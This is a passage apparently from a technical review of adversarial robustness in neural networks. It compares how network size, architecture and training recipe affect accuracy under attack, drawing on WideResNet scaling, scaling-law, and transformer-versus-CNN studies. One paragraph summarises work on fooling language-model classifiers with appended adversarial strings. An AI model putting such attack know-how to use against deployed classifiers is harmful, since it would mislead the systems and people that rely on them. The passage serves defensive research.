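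The loss function controls much of this. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), on networks that label every pixel of an image, describes how to control it with the temperature, a factor that multiplies the scores before the loss is computed. When the temperature is high, a small margin already gives a low loss, so training concentrates on getting labels right. When it is low, training keeps widening the margins of images the network already classifies correctly.

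For this reason, ranking architectures by certified accuracy at a single perturbation limit can be misleading. Hu and colleagues' comparison includes two earlier designs, CPL and SLL, which both have 236 million parameters. At 108/255, SLL certifies 47.1% of images and CPL 33.0%. At 36/255 they are nearly equal, at 64.8% and 64.4%, and on clean images CPL leads by 78.5% to 73.3%. The 14-point gap at 108/255 therefore can't all be credited to SLL's design, because at least part of it comes from the two networks striking a different balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

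On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the largest LipNeXt gives up little clean accuracy for its guarantee, reaching 92.7%. The loss is still large when the limit is wider or the task is harder. The $L_\infty$-distance network with 33.30% certified accuracy at 8/255 was about 30 points less accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has no guarantee. On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter network that Hu and colleagues trained for an $L_2$ limit of 1 had 41.0% clean accuracy, while the same architecture trained for 36/255 had 57.0%.

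## Experiments that enlarge one design

When researchers make a network wider or deeper and repeat the adversarial training, it usually becomes more robust, as the capacity claim predicts. But most of the gain comes from the first increases in size, and the amount gained depends heavily on the training recipe.

### Tiny digit readers and wide networks

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a small convolutional network with 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in a fully connected layer, then repeatedly doubled all three numbers. They trained every size on clean digits, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples. The adversarial examples had an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

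Under PGD training, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, although networks of that size could learn to classify clean digits. This is probably why robust accuracy stayed at about 10% below 200,000 parameters, since a constant label is right for about one digit in ten and no perturbation can change it. The larger the network, the better it fitted the attacked digits. After four doublings, the network classified 93.2% of digits correctly under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% when the attack took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. Size helped a little even without adversarial training, but only against one-step attacks.

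On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network with a version that had ten times as many channels, and again the wider network had a lower loss on adversarial examples. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports nearly the same comparison, using a 34-layer network and the same form of adversarial training. Widening the network tenfold, which gave it roughly a hundred times as many parameters, raised clean accuracy from 77.3% to 85.6% but robust accuracy under PGD-20 only from 48.0% to 50.1%. A network of half that width had slightly higher robust accuracy, at 50.9%.

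### Twelve sizes of WideResNet

Most later work on CIFAR-10 uses WideResNets, which are residual networks with extra channels. WRN-28-10, for example, has 28 layers and is 10 times as wide as the basic design. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained twelve sizes with the same recipe, once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier. They tested the networks with a combination of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at the usual limit of 8/255, without and with the extra photographs.

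| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.8 / 58.4 | 51.8 / 59.8 | 51.8 / 59.9 |
| 34 | 51.2 / 58.5 | 51.1 / 59.6 | 52.9 / 60.9 |
| 40 | 51.9 / 59.5 | 52.2 / 60.4 | 53.2 / 61.0 |
| 46 | 52.0 / 59.4 | 52.7 / 60.6 | 53.2 / 61.1 |

The largest network has about 262 million parameters, seven times as many as the smallest, which has 36 million. It scores 2.4 points higher than the smallest without the extra photographs and 2.7 points higher with them. Ten training runs of the smallest network varied by only about ±0.2 points, so the overall trend is real, but many of the gains from one size to the next are too small to tell from noise.

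Even within one design, robustness depends on more than parameter count. WRN-28-20 and WRN-46-15 both have about 147 million parameters, but WRN-46-15, which is deeper, is more robust by 0.96 points without the extra photographs and 0.66 points with them. How best to divide a fixed amount of computation between depth and width is a separate question that requires comparisons at equal FLOPs.

On the smallest network, several changes to the training recipe had larger effects than the sevenfold increase in size. Adding the photographs and training for longer raised robust accuracy by 7.6 points. Removing weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, lowered it by 5.1 points, and replacing the stepwise learning-rate schedule with a smooth one lowered it by 3.3. Averaging the weights over the course of training raised it by about 1.4 points, and using TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial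 training, raised it by 1.1.

Gowal and colleagues then combined the useful changes with a smoother activation function. A WRN-28-10 trained with extra photographs reached 62.80% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.53% for the best earlier network of the same size. A WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters reached 65.88%. The better recipe and choice of photographs gained 3.3 points at a fixed size, and making the network seven times larger gained another 3.1.

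Gradient masking also appeared in a large network, a WRN-70-16 trained with a loss called MART. Its robust accuracy was 71.08% under PGD-20 but only 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

### Why width can make a network less stable

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly and no permitted perturbation changes the label. Wu and colleagues measured the first condition with clean accuracy and the second with perturbation stability, which they defined as the share of images whose label stays the same under every permitted perturbation. The label need not be correct, so the collapsed digit networks were perfectly stable even though they were nearly useless as classifiers.

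Adversarial training has to balance the two, and Wu and colleagues write its objective in a form that makes the balance explicit:

$$\min_\theta \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\max_{\|\hat x_i-x_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(L(\theta,\hat x_i,y_i)-L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises any increase in loss that an attacker can cause, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. With $\lambda=1$ the clean losses cancel, which leaves the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES has the same structure, but its penalty measures how far the attack moves the network's output probabilities.

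People usually tuned $\lambda$ on a small network and reused the value on large ones, because adversarial training of large networks is slow. Wu and colleagues instead trained three widths of WRN-34 with TRADES at six values of $\lambda$. The table shows the results for each width at the common setting, $\lambda = 6$, and then at the best setting for that width. Parameter counts are approximate, and robust accuracy is measured under PGD-20.

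| Width | Parameters | $\lambda$ | Clean (%) | Stable (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5M | 6 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 |
| 5 | 12M | 6 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 |
| 10 | 46M | 6 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| 1 | 0.5M | 9 | 73.8 | 71.9 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 12M | 12 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 46M | 18 | 82.2 | 72.0 | 56.4 |

At $\lambda=6$, each increase in width raises clean accuracy and lowers stability. Between widths 5 and 10 the two effects roughly cancel, so robust accuracy stops rising. A stronger penalty restores the stability but lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and the wide network has more clean accuracy to lose.

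With the best $\lambda$ for each width, all three networks are about 72% stable. Clean and robust accuracy both rise by 8.4 points from width 1 to width 10, so the widest network's whole advantage comes from labelling more images correctly. The returns diminish quickly, since going from 0.5 to 12 million parameters gained 7.6 points and going from 12 to 46 million gained 0.8.

The equal stability occurs only with TRADES. With the older form of adversarial training, stability at the best $\lambda$ still fell as the network widened, from 70.3% to 65.7%. But tuning still helped, since widening the network tenfold gained 6.5 points when each width had its own $\lambda$, compared with 2.1 points at $\lambda=1$. The best $\lambda$ for the widest network was the largest one tried, so a stronger penalty might have done better.

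Wu and colleagues explain the drop in stability through the local Lipschitz constant $L_{\text{loc}}$, the steepest slope of the loss within the permitted region around an image. No attack can raise the loss by more than $\epsilon L_{\text{loc}}$. For very wide fully connected networks in the lazy-training regime, with width $m$ and depth $H$, they prove that this slope is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$. But this is only an upper bound, and a later bound by Zhu and colleagues eventually falls as width increases. Wu and colleagues' measurements are better evidence, since the largest gradient found during the attack at each training step was generally larger in the wider networks.

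Comparing architectures at the same fixed $\lambda$ can unfairly favour the smaller network. On CIFAR-100, width 5 narrowly beat width 10 at $\lambda=6$, by 30.7% to 30.5%. When each width used the best of three settings, width 10 won by 33.0% to 31.6%.

To avoid tuning every large network by hand, Wu and colleagues tune a thin network, record the ratio between its clean loss and its penalty, and adjust $\lambda$ in larger networks to keep that ratio. For WRN-34-10, this took 50 GPU-hours instead of 192 and worked equally well. The resulting network reached 54.73% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size. Two published networks with twice the width and about four times the parameters reached 53.42% and 53.74%. A better penalty setting therefore made a smaller network more robust than larger ones of the same design.

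### A scaling law for adversarial training

Larger networks also need more data, so an experiment that enlarges the network and leaves the data alone may underestimate how much size helps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) varied both. They used TRADES to train eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters. Because CIFAR-10 is too small for this, they used generative models to produce up to 100 million images and, with rare exceptions, trained on each image only once.

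They made seven sets of images of different quality, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images. A lower FID means more realistic images, and their sets ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. Their main formula for the loss on attacked test images is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E',$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term is the loss caused by the network being too small, and the second is the loss caused by having too little data. $E'$ is what would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on the quality of the images. Doubling $N$ removes a fixed fraction of the first term and doesn't touch the other two, so the benefit of size alone runs out.

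Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formula's basic constants to 40 training runs on their most realistic set, then used three other sets to estimate the effect of image quality. The finished formula accurately predicted the loss on two sets they had left out of the fit.

They found that training takes about $7822\,ND$ FLOPs, whereas the usual estimate for language models is $6ND$. The figure is higher mainly because the convolutions in a WideResNet use each weight about 145 times per image on average, and the ten-step attack multiplies the computation by about nine ($6\times145\times9$ is close to 7,800). The $7822\,ND$ estimate was accurate to within 1% for every network they trained. Computation is therefore nearly proportional to parameters within this family, so the experiment can't show which of these two measures of capacity matters for robustness.

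For a fixed amount of training computation, the formula gives the best balance between network size $N$ and amount of data $D$. The optimal $N$ grows as $\text{FLOPs}^a$ and the optimal $D$ as $\text{FLOPs}^b$, with $a=\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ and $b=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With realistic images, both exponents are close to one half ($a=0.48$ and $b=0.52$ in one fit), so a hundred times more computation should go toward a network about ten times larger and about ten times more images. With the least realistic images, extra images are worth less, so more of the added computation should go into the network. A simpler method of fitting gave $a=0.73$ and $b=0.27$ in that case.

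By this standard, the best earlier network was too large. Wang and colleagues had trained a WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters, that reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation to train a WRN-82-8, with 79 million parameters, on more images, and it reached 71.59%. With more computation, they trained a WRN-94-16 (about 366 million parameters) on 500 million samples, and it reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. A network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss.

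### The predicted ceiling

Even with perfectly realistic images, the fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of the time. Their best network took a little over $10^{21}$ FLOPs, so the forecast extrapolates to nearly a billion times more computation. Small errors in the fit could move the ceiling by several points, and different ways of fitting gave 0.48 and 0.52 for the loss that remains with perfect images.

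They also looked into why no network could get past this level. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had got wrong, without being told the answers. The three averaged about 64% correct, 25 percentage points lower than on the same images before the attack. If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

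The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attack had removed any clear sign of the original class. For 39% of these, most human viewers made the same mistake as the network, because the attacked picture now looked like something else. A change of 8/255 per colour value, which is invisible on most photographs, can apparently alter what a blurry 32×32 picture seems to show. With the invalid images removed, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49% and the estimate for humans was 96.46%.

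The close match between people and formula is partly luck. The attack targeted the network, not the viewers, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness in the same sense. There were also only three viewers, all from the research team. The invalid images, which make up 7% of the test set, are firmer evidence, because a network of any size or topology could only guess a label that is no longer visible in the picture.

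### Records set by one family

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In early 2024, its best CIFAR-10 entry for the usual perturbation limit had an accuracy of 71.07%. Peng and colleagues had achieved this by modifying the architecture of Wang and colleagues' WideResNet. They gained 0.38 points, which is less than the standard error of a single measurement. Bartoldson and colleagues then gained almost three points with unmodified WideResNets. The table compares results under AutoAttack from 2020 to 2024.

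| Result | Network | Parameters | Extra images | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 267M | none | 57.20 |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 267M | photographs | 65.88 |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 267M | generated | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-82-8 | 79M | generated | 71.59 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 366M | generated | 73.71 |

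The robust accuracy of WRN-70-16 rose by 13.5 points, with no change in its size, as people found better data and training methods. This gain is several times larger than any in the table from enlarging the network.

In the table, the WideResNet with 79 million parameters beat the one with 267 million, although both have the same topology. A small network can therefore beat a large one because of its data or its proportions, so the smaller network's win in a comparison like the one by Guo and colleagues is not enough to show that its topology is better.

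But these experiments can't show that topology is irrelevant, because they keep it fixed. A different topology would have its own values of $A$ and $\alpha$ in the scaling law, and it might have a lower loss at every size. Wu and colleagues also widened a second design, DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers. Its robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 44.8% to 55.9%. Size evidently helps both designs, but Wu and colleagues didn't compare them at the same size, so their results don't show which is better.

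### Language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran the corresponding experiment on text. They turned language models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, then attacked them by appending a short string chosen to flip the answer. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Without adversarial training, size helped on some tasks and not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Adversarial training helped at every size. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples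 to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each example takes more computation to process. They were also more robust when the attacker inserted the string a little before the end of the text, although no model was reliably robust when it came at the beginning. For a model of a given size, doubling computation helps the attacker more than the defender. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues.

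## Comparisons of existing network families

Researchers can compare designs without training new networks by attacking many that already exist. These usually come in families, each a basic design in several sizes. If size matters most, large networks from different families should be about equally robust, but if design matters most, networks from the same family should score alike whatever their size.

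### Eighteen ImageNet networks

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 networks from seven families, with between 0.5 million and 144 million parameters. All had ordinary training and sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. For each test image that a network classified correctly, the researchers searched for the smallest change that would make the network give it a randomly chosen wrong label. They then averaged the sizes of these changes for each network. A larger average means a more robust network.

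Networks from the same family scored alike despite their different sizes, so Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size. The most robust network was AlexNet, the oldest, with 60 million parameters and only 56.9% accuracy on clean images. Across six of the networks, the average $L_\infty$ change closely followed

$$\text{distortion} = \big[\,2.9\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}) + 6.2\,\big]\times 10^{-2}.$$

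With pixel values between 0 and 1, this gives 0.038 for AlexNet, 0.018 for a 152-layer ResNet and 0.011 for NASNet, the most accurate of the 18. Parameter count can't explain this order, because the ResNet has almost exactly as many parameters as AlexNet and NASNet has about 50% more. Su and colleagues themselves compare AlexNet with a MobileNet of about 1.4 million parameters that was more vulnerable on every measure. That example is weaker because the larger network is the more robust one, as the capacity claim predicts.

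Su and colleagues fitted the formula to the networks on the frontier, meaning those that no other network beat on both accuracy and robustness. Along any such frontier, robustness falls as accuracy rises, by definition, so the choice of networks guaranteed part of the trade-off in the formula. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, however, the deeper networks were generally more accurate than the shallower ones, and fooling them took slightly larger $L_\infty$ changes.

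Differences in accuracy could also distort the ranking by changing which images count toward each network's average. AlexNet classifies only the easier photographs correctly, so its average might cover images that are hard to push into another class. Su and colleagues checked this on 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, and the trend became steeper.

Ordinary training is a more serious problem because it doesn't penalise a network for being sensitive to small changes. The distance to the nearest adversarial example is instead a by-product of the optimiser, the data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and other choices made to improve accuracy. The 18 networks differed in these choices as well as in architecture, so the ranking can't show which design would be the most robust after adversarial training.

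Su and colleagues also tested the adversarial examples made for each network on every other network, 306 pairs in all. Most of the examples fooled only networks from the same family, though those made for VGG networks also fooled many networks from other families. This is further evidence that networks in the same family share weaknesses, but those weaknesses may come from their training as well as their design.

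### RobustART and a shared training recipe

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark of the same name to remove this confusion. They trained 49 published architectures from 15 families on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data, with the same augmentation and the same type of learning-rate schedule. They also sampled 1,200 smaller networks from three supernets. Their main score is the share of a network's correctly classified images that none of a set of attacks causes it to misclassify.

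In most families, robustness rose with size, and for almost all architectures the trend was the same whether size was measured in parameters or FLOPs. The lightweight MobileNets and ShuffleNets didn't reliably improve with size, and the EfficientNets became less robust to $L_\infty$ attacks as they grew. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because larger EfficientNets take larger images, which give an attacker more pixels to change. The smallest takes images 224 pixels a side and the third smallest takes 260, which is 35% more pixels. Increasing the input size alone also lowered robustness in the networks they sampled from a supernet.

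Architecture still mattered with the shared recipe. The WideResNet WRN-101-2 and the plainer convolutional network RepVGG-B3 have almost the same parameter count and clean accuracy. Under PGD with a limit of 0.5/255, WRN-101-2 scored 36.6% and RepVGG-B3 scored 23.7%. Under the whole set of attacks, they scored 9.6% and 4.1%, respectively.

Transformers took the top five places under AutoAttack, although convolutional networks led on clean images. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses attention, which lets each patch draw on information from every other patch. Swin, another transformer, instead restricts attention to local windows and gradually reduces the resolution, as convolutional networks do. Its robustness was closer to that of convolutional networks.

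The transformers' lead applies only to very small perturbations. ViT-B/16 withstood every attack in the set on 22.3% of its correctly classified images at the smallest limits (0.5/255 for $L_\infty$), on 0.06% at the middle ones (2/255) and on none at 8/255. The ranking of families also changed with the test. Under PGD, the transformer DeiT was more robust than the convolutional ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255.

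Part of the training recipe also differed. Convolutional networks used SGD, the basic form of gradient descent. Transformers train badly with SGD, so they used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. The choice of optimizer can affect robustness as much as the architecture does. When Tang and colleagues trained a MobileNetV3 with AdamW instead of SGD, its score under PGD rose from 11.4% to 21.6%, but AdamW usually made ordinary ResNets less robust.

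A shared training recipe can also suit one family better than another. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% clean accuracy with the shared recipe and 75.1% with the heavy augmentation that transformers normally get. Its robustness score fell from 22.3% to 18.7% with the heavier augmentation, but only from 14.8% to 14.0% over the whole test set.

### Transformers and ResNets at the same size

Comparisons after adversarial training are more informative, because networks can then resist changes of a realistic size. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters to a transformer with 86 million, and had trained the two differently. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, and trained both for 100 epochs. After ordinary training, DeiT-S had an accuracy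 of 22.1% under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 had 17.8%, with changes to the image limited to 0.001, about a quarter of one colour level. At 4/255, the usual $L_\infty$ limit on ImageNet, both scored zero.

Bai and colleagues then trained both DeiT-S and the ResNet adversarially with perturbations of up to 4/255. DeiT-S at first failed to learn because images that were both heavily augmented and attacked were too hard for it. It succeeded once they increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs. DeiT-S could also be trained with the ResNet's recipe, but its accuracy under PGD-100 was then 8.4 points lower. The ResNet's training collapsed with AdamW, the optimiser used for DeiT-S. The final comparison kept each network's own optimiser and augmentation, so it matched size and training length but not the full recipe.

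In this comparison, DeiT-S scored 35.50% under AutoAttack and the ResNet scored 26.41%. But the ResNet used the activation function ReLU, which has a kink at zero, while DeiT-S used GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. With GELU, the ResNet scored 35.51%, which closed the gap without changing the parameter count. Bai and colleagues treat GELU as part of the transformers' recipe, but an activation function is one of the network's operations, so this result supports the topology claim, though not the idea that attention is more robust than convolution.

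Training also explained another large gap under an attack that pastes up to four textured patches onto the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S scored 47.7% and the ResNet 19.7%. DeiT-S had been trained with augmentations that included CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another. The ResNet reached 52.4% when it was trained with CutMix and a second type of augmentation.

### Modern convolutional networks catch up

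Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, showed that changing only the training recipe can make a transformer much more robust. They used XCiT-S12, which has 26 million parameters and a modified form of attention. With the usual transformer recipe, it scored 28.70% under AutoAttack, about seven points below the ResNet-50 with GELU. Raising the perturbation limit gradually during early training brought the score to 29.36%, removing the heavy augmentation brought it to 38.78%, and increasing weight decay tenfold brought it to 41.78%. This was six points above the ResNet, which hadn't been retrained with the new recipe.

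The new recipe also worked well for ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that uses many design details from transformers. ConvNeXt-T reached 44.44%, beating XCiT-S12 at a similar size, even though Debenedetti and colleagues had developed the recipe on an XCiT.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) made the most detailed comparison in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They compared ConvNeXt-T, the transformer ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, an intermediate design that keeps the ViT's large patches and constant resolution but replaces attention with convolutions. All three need between 4.3 and 4.6 billion FLOPs per image. ConvNeXt-T has 28.6 million parameters and the other two have about 22 million.

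They also tried replacing the stem, the part that first turns pixels into features. The standard stem cuts the image into separate patches, while the new one applies a few small convolutions. The table shows robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack at 4/255, first with the standard stem and then the convolutional one. Each row adds a change to the recipe in the row above.

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
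|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, light augmentation, 50 passes | 37.1 / 37.6 | 31.7 / 33.5 | 31.8 / 34.4 |
| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 41.6 / 42.2 | 38.9 / 41.8 | 39.1 / 44.3 |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5 / 47.5 | 38.5 / 42.1 | 39.2 / 44.0 |
| 300 passes | 48.6 / 49.5 | 44.2 / 45.9 | 44.0 / 48.1 |

The training recipe improved every network by 11 to 14 points and also affected which network scored higher. With the convolutional stem, ViT-S led ConvNeXt-T by 2.1 points after the second step but trailed it by 3.5 after the third. A comparison that stopped at either step would have misled readers about the two designs, even though both networks were trained the same way.

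Replacing attention with convolution made almost no difference in the standard-stem networks, where ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S were always within 0.7 points of each other. With the convolutional stem, the attention network scored 0.9 to 2.5 points higher. ConvNeXt-T beat Isotropic ConvNeXt-S by more, up to 8 points with the standard stem, so the overall layout seems to matter more than the choice between attention and convolution. But ConvNeXt-T has 28% more parameters, which may explain part of that gap.

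The stem is good evidence for the topology claim. It raised ViT-S from 44.0% to 48.1% while adding only 3% to its parameters and 9% to its FLOPs. The networks with the new stem had 100 extra passes of ordinary training before the adversarial training began, but the stem also added 2.6 points when training started from random weights, where neither version had this advantage.

The next table shows how closely these comparisons matched the two sides. Each cell gives the transformer first, and FLOPs are in billions.

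| Comparison | Parameters | FLOPs | Pre-training | Adversarial training recipe | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues: DeiT-S, ResNet-50 with GELU | 22M, 25M | 4.6, 4.1 | none | same length, different optimiser and augmentation | 35.5, 35.5 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues: XCiT-S12, ConvNeXt-T | 26M, 29M | 4.8, 4.5 | none | same | 41.8, 44.4 |
| Singh and colleagues: ViT-S, ConvNeXt-T, new stems | 23M, 29M | 5.0, 4.6 | ImageNet for both | same | 48.1, 49.5 |
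| Singh and colleagues: ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B, new stems | 87M, 89M | 17.9, 16.0 | ImageNet for both | same | 54.7, 56.1 |

After the networks were matched, transformers no longer had an advantage against $L_\infty$ attacks. Convolutional networks had a small lead. The last three comparisons used 5,000 test images, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a 1.4-point lead with one training run per network isn't conclusive.

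In the last two rows, size predicts robustness better than family does. In both families, the large network has roughly three to four times as many parameters and FLOPs as the small one, and its robust accuracy is about 6.6 points higher. At either size, the families differ by about 1.4 points. Su and colleagues concluded the opposite, but these rows cover only two modern families trained with a carefully tuned recipe.

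Differences in training can easily hide the effects of both size and architecture. Singh and colleagues list three adversarially trained versions of ViT-B with the standard stem, which score 43.0%, 50.0% and 53.5%, and two versions of Swin-B, which score 48.1% and 56.2%. Depending on which versions are compared, Swin-B scores anywhere from 5 points lower than ViT-B to 13 points higher.

### Attacks that training didn't cover

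Transformers do better than convolutional networks when the attack uses a different norm from the one used in training. Singh and colleagues trained only against $L_\infty$ perturbations but also tested with $L_1$ attacks, which limit the total change to pixel values, and with $L_2$ attacks. The large ViT with the new stem scored 56.3% under $L_2$ and 32.1% under $L_1$, compared with 49.1% and 23.3% for the large ConvNeXt. They concluded there was "no clear winner". *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 after $L_\infty$ training. Convolutional networks did better under $L_\infty$ attacks, but under an $L_1$ attack, the transformer PVTv2 scored 46.14% and a ResNet 15.90%. Transformers often kept this advantage when the researchers matched model sizes.

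Even this advantage depends on the setup. Among Singh and colleagues' small networks with the standard stem, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T had nearly the same robust accuracy under $L_2$ attacks after the full training recipe, at 37.5% and 38.0%. The convolutional stem raised both by more than 10 percentage points.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer rankings haven't settled the question. In *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit with its own ImageNet benchmark, the five most robust adversarially trained networks are all transformers. The benchmark leaves out some extremely large models to make the comparison fairer, but it includes networks from other sources that were trained with different recipes. Debenedetti and colleagues had earlier learned from the toolkit's developers that even a previous set of models had been trained in different ways. The ranking therefore can't show whether transformers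 would still lead if all the networks were trained the same way.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that parameter count doesn't correlate with robustness and that transformers outperform convolutional networks. Its robustness score measures how much a network relies on different spatial frequencies in the image, from broad shapes to fine detail. The score may be related to robust accuracy, but it doesn't measure accuracy under attack, so the result doesn't contradict the near-ties in the comparisons of adversarially trained networks.

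*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four networks with the same perturbation limit of 4/255. ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and strong augmentation, while ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule with SGD. Any advantage over the ResNet could come from this difference in training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that studies comparing transformers and convolutional networks have focused on performance and haven't analysed what attention does during adversarial training.

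### When families differ in several ways at once

Network families typically differ in layout, stem, activation function, input size and training recipe. Adding more networks from the same families hardly helps to separate these factors, because networks in a family share most of them. Su and colleagues' 18 networks are therefore closer to seven independent observations than to 18. Tang and colleagues have 15 families, but in their main comparison every transformer used AdamW and every convolutional network used SGD. No statistical adjustment can separate the optimiser's effect from the family's in such data.

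Comparing existing networks can still refute general claims. WRN-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 have nearly the same number of parameters and were trained with the same recipe but differ in robustness, so parameter count and recipe can't fully determine robustness. A single ResNet that is as robust as a transformer of its size refutes the claim that transformers are always more robust. Rankings also help someone who has to choose a ready-made network and doesn't care why it is robust.

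To find which part of a network causes a difference in robustness, researchers have to change that part and keep the rest the same, as Bai and colleagues did with GELU and Singh and colleagues did with the stem. Even then, the result may hold only for the network tested. With the full training recipe, for example, a convolutional stem added 4.1 points to ViT-S but only 0.9 to ConvNeXt-T.

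## Networks found by searching for robustness

The candidates in an architecture search are built from the same parts and trained alike, so comparing them avoids some of the confusion of comparing whole families of networks. But they still differ in size, and if size improves robustness, a search that rewards robustness will tend to pick the larger ones.

### An early search that counted parameters

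Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, asked whether larger networks are more robust because they have more parameters or because they are more accurate on clean images. They searched for robust architectures using reinforcement learning, in which a controller proposes networks and learns from a reward for each one. They trained each network for ten passes through 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, with half the images in each batch adversarially perturbed. The reward was the network's accuracy on held-out images attacked with FGSM at 8/255.

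They ran the search once with training examples from a one-step attack and once with examples from seven-step PGD. They gave the best design from each search more filters and trained it for 100 epochs. A third search selected only for clean accuracy. Its best network had 4.9 million parameters, while the two robust networks had 2.3 and 3.5 million. The network from the PGD search was 17% more accurate under PGD than the one selected for clean accuracy, so the more robust network didn't need more parameters.

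Cubuk and colleagues also examined 9,360 networks trained during the first search. Accuracy under FGSM was only weakly correlated with parameter count but strongly correlated with clean accuracy. They suggested that enlarging a network makes it more robust mainly by making it more accurate. Wu and colleagues later found a similar pattern in WideResNets trained with TRADES. But clean accuracy didn't fully explain robustness: among networks with more than 85% clean accuracy, accuracy under FGSM still varied over a range of 22 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.6.

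The weak correlation with size is limited evidence about the effect of size. Training for ten passes through half the data favours designs that learn quickly, and a large network may need more training before its advantage appears. The networks were also trained and scored on one-step attacks, and Mądry and colleagues had found that networks trained that way can lack any robustness against PGD.

### RobNet, step by step

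Guo and colleagues wanted to know what robust designs have in common, which requires studying many designs rather than only the best one. They searched for a cell, a small block of layers that the network repeats. Each cell takes the outputs of the previous two cells and computes four intermediate results, which allows 14 connections. Each connection can have a separable convolution (which needs less computation because it filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels), an identity operation that leaves its input unchanged, both, or neither. With four options for each of 14 connections, there are $4^{14}$, or about 270 million, possible cells.

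They then trained a supernet adversarially. For each batch of images, they switched off a random selection of operations, ran seven-step PGD against the remaining network, and updated its weights on the attacked images. They drew 1,000 random designs from the finished supernet, each with its inherited weights, and gave every design three more epochs of adversarial training. This finetuning raised robust accuracy considerably, since the shared weights had been a compromise among all the candidates. The 1,000 designs averaged 50.3% accuracy under PGD, but many scored far lower.

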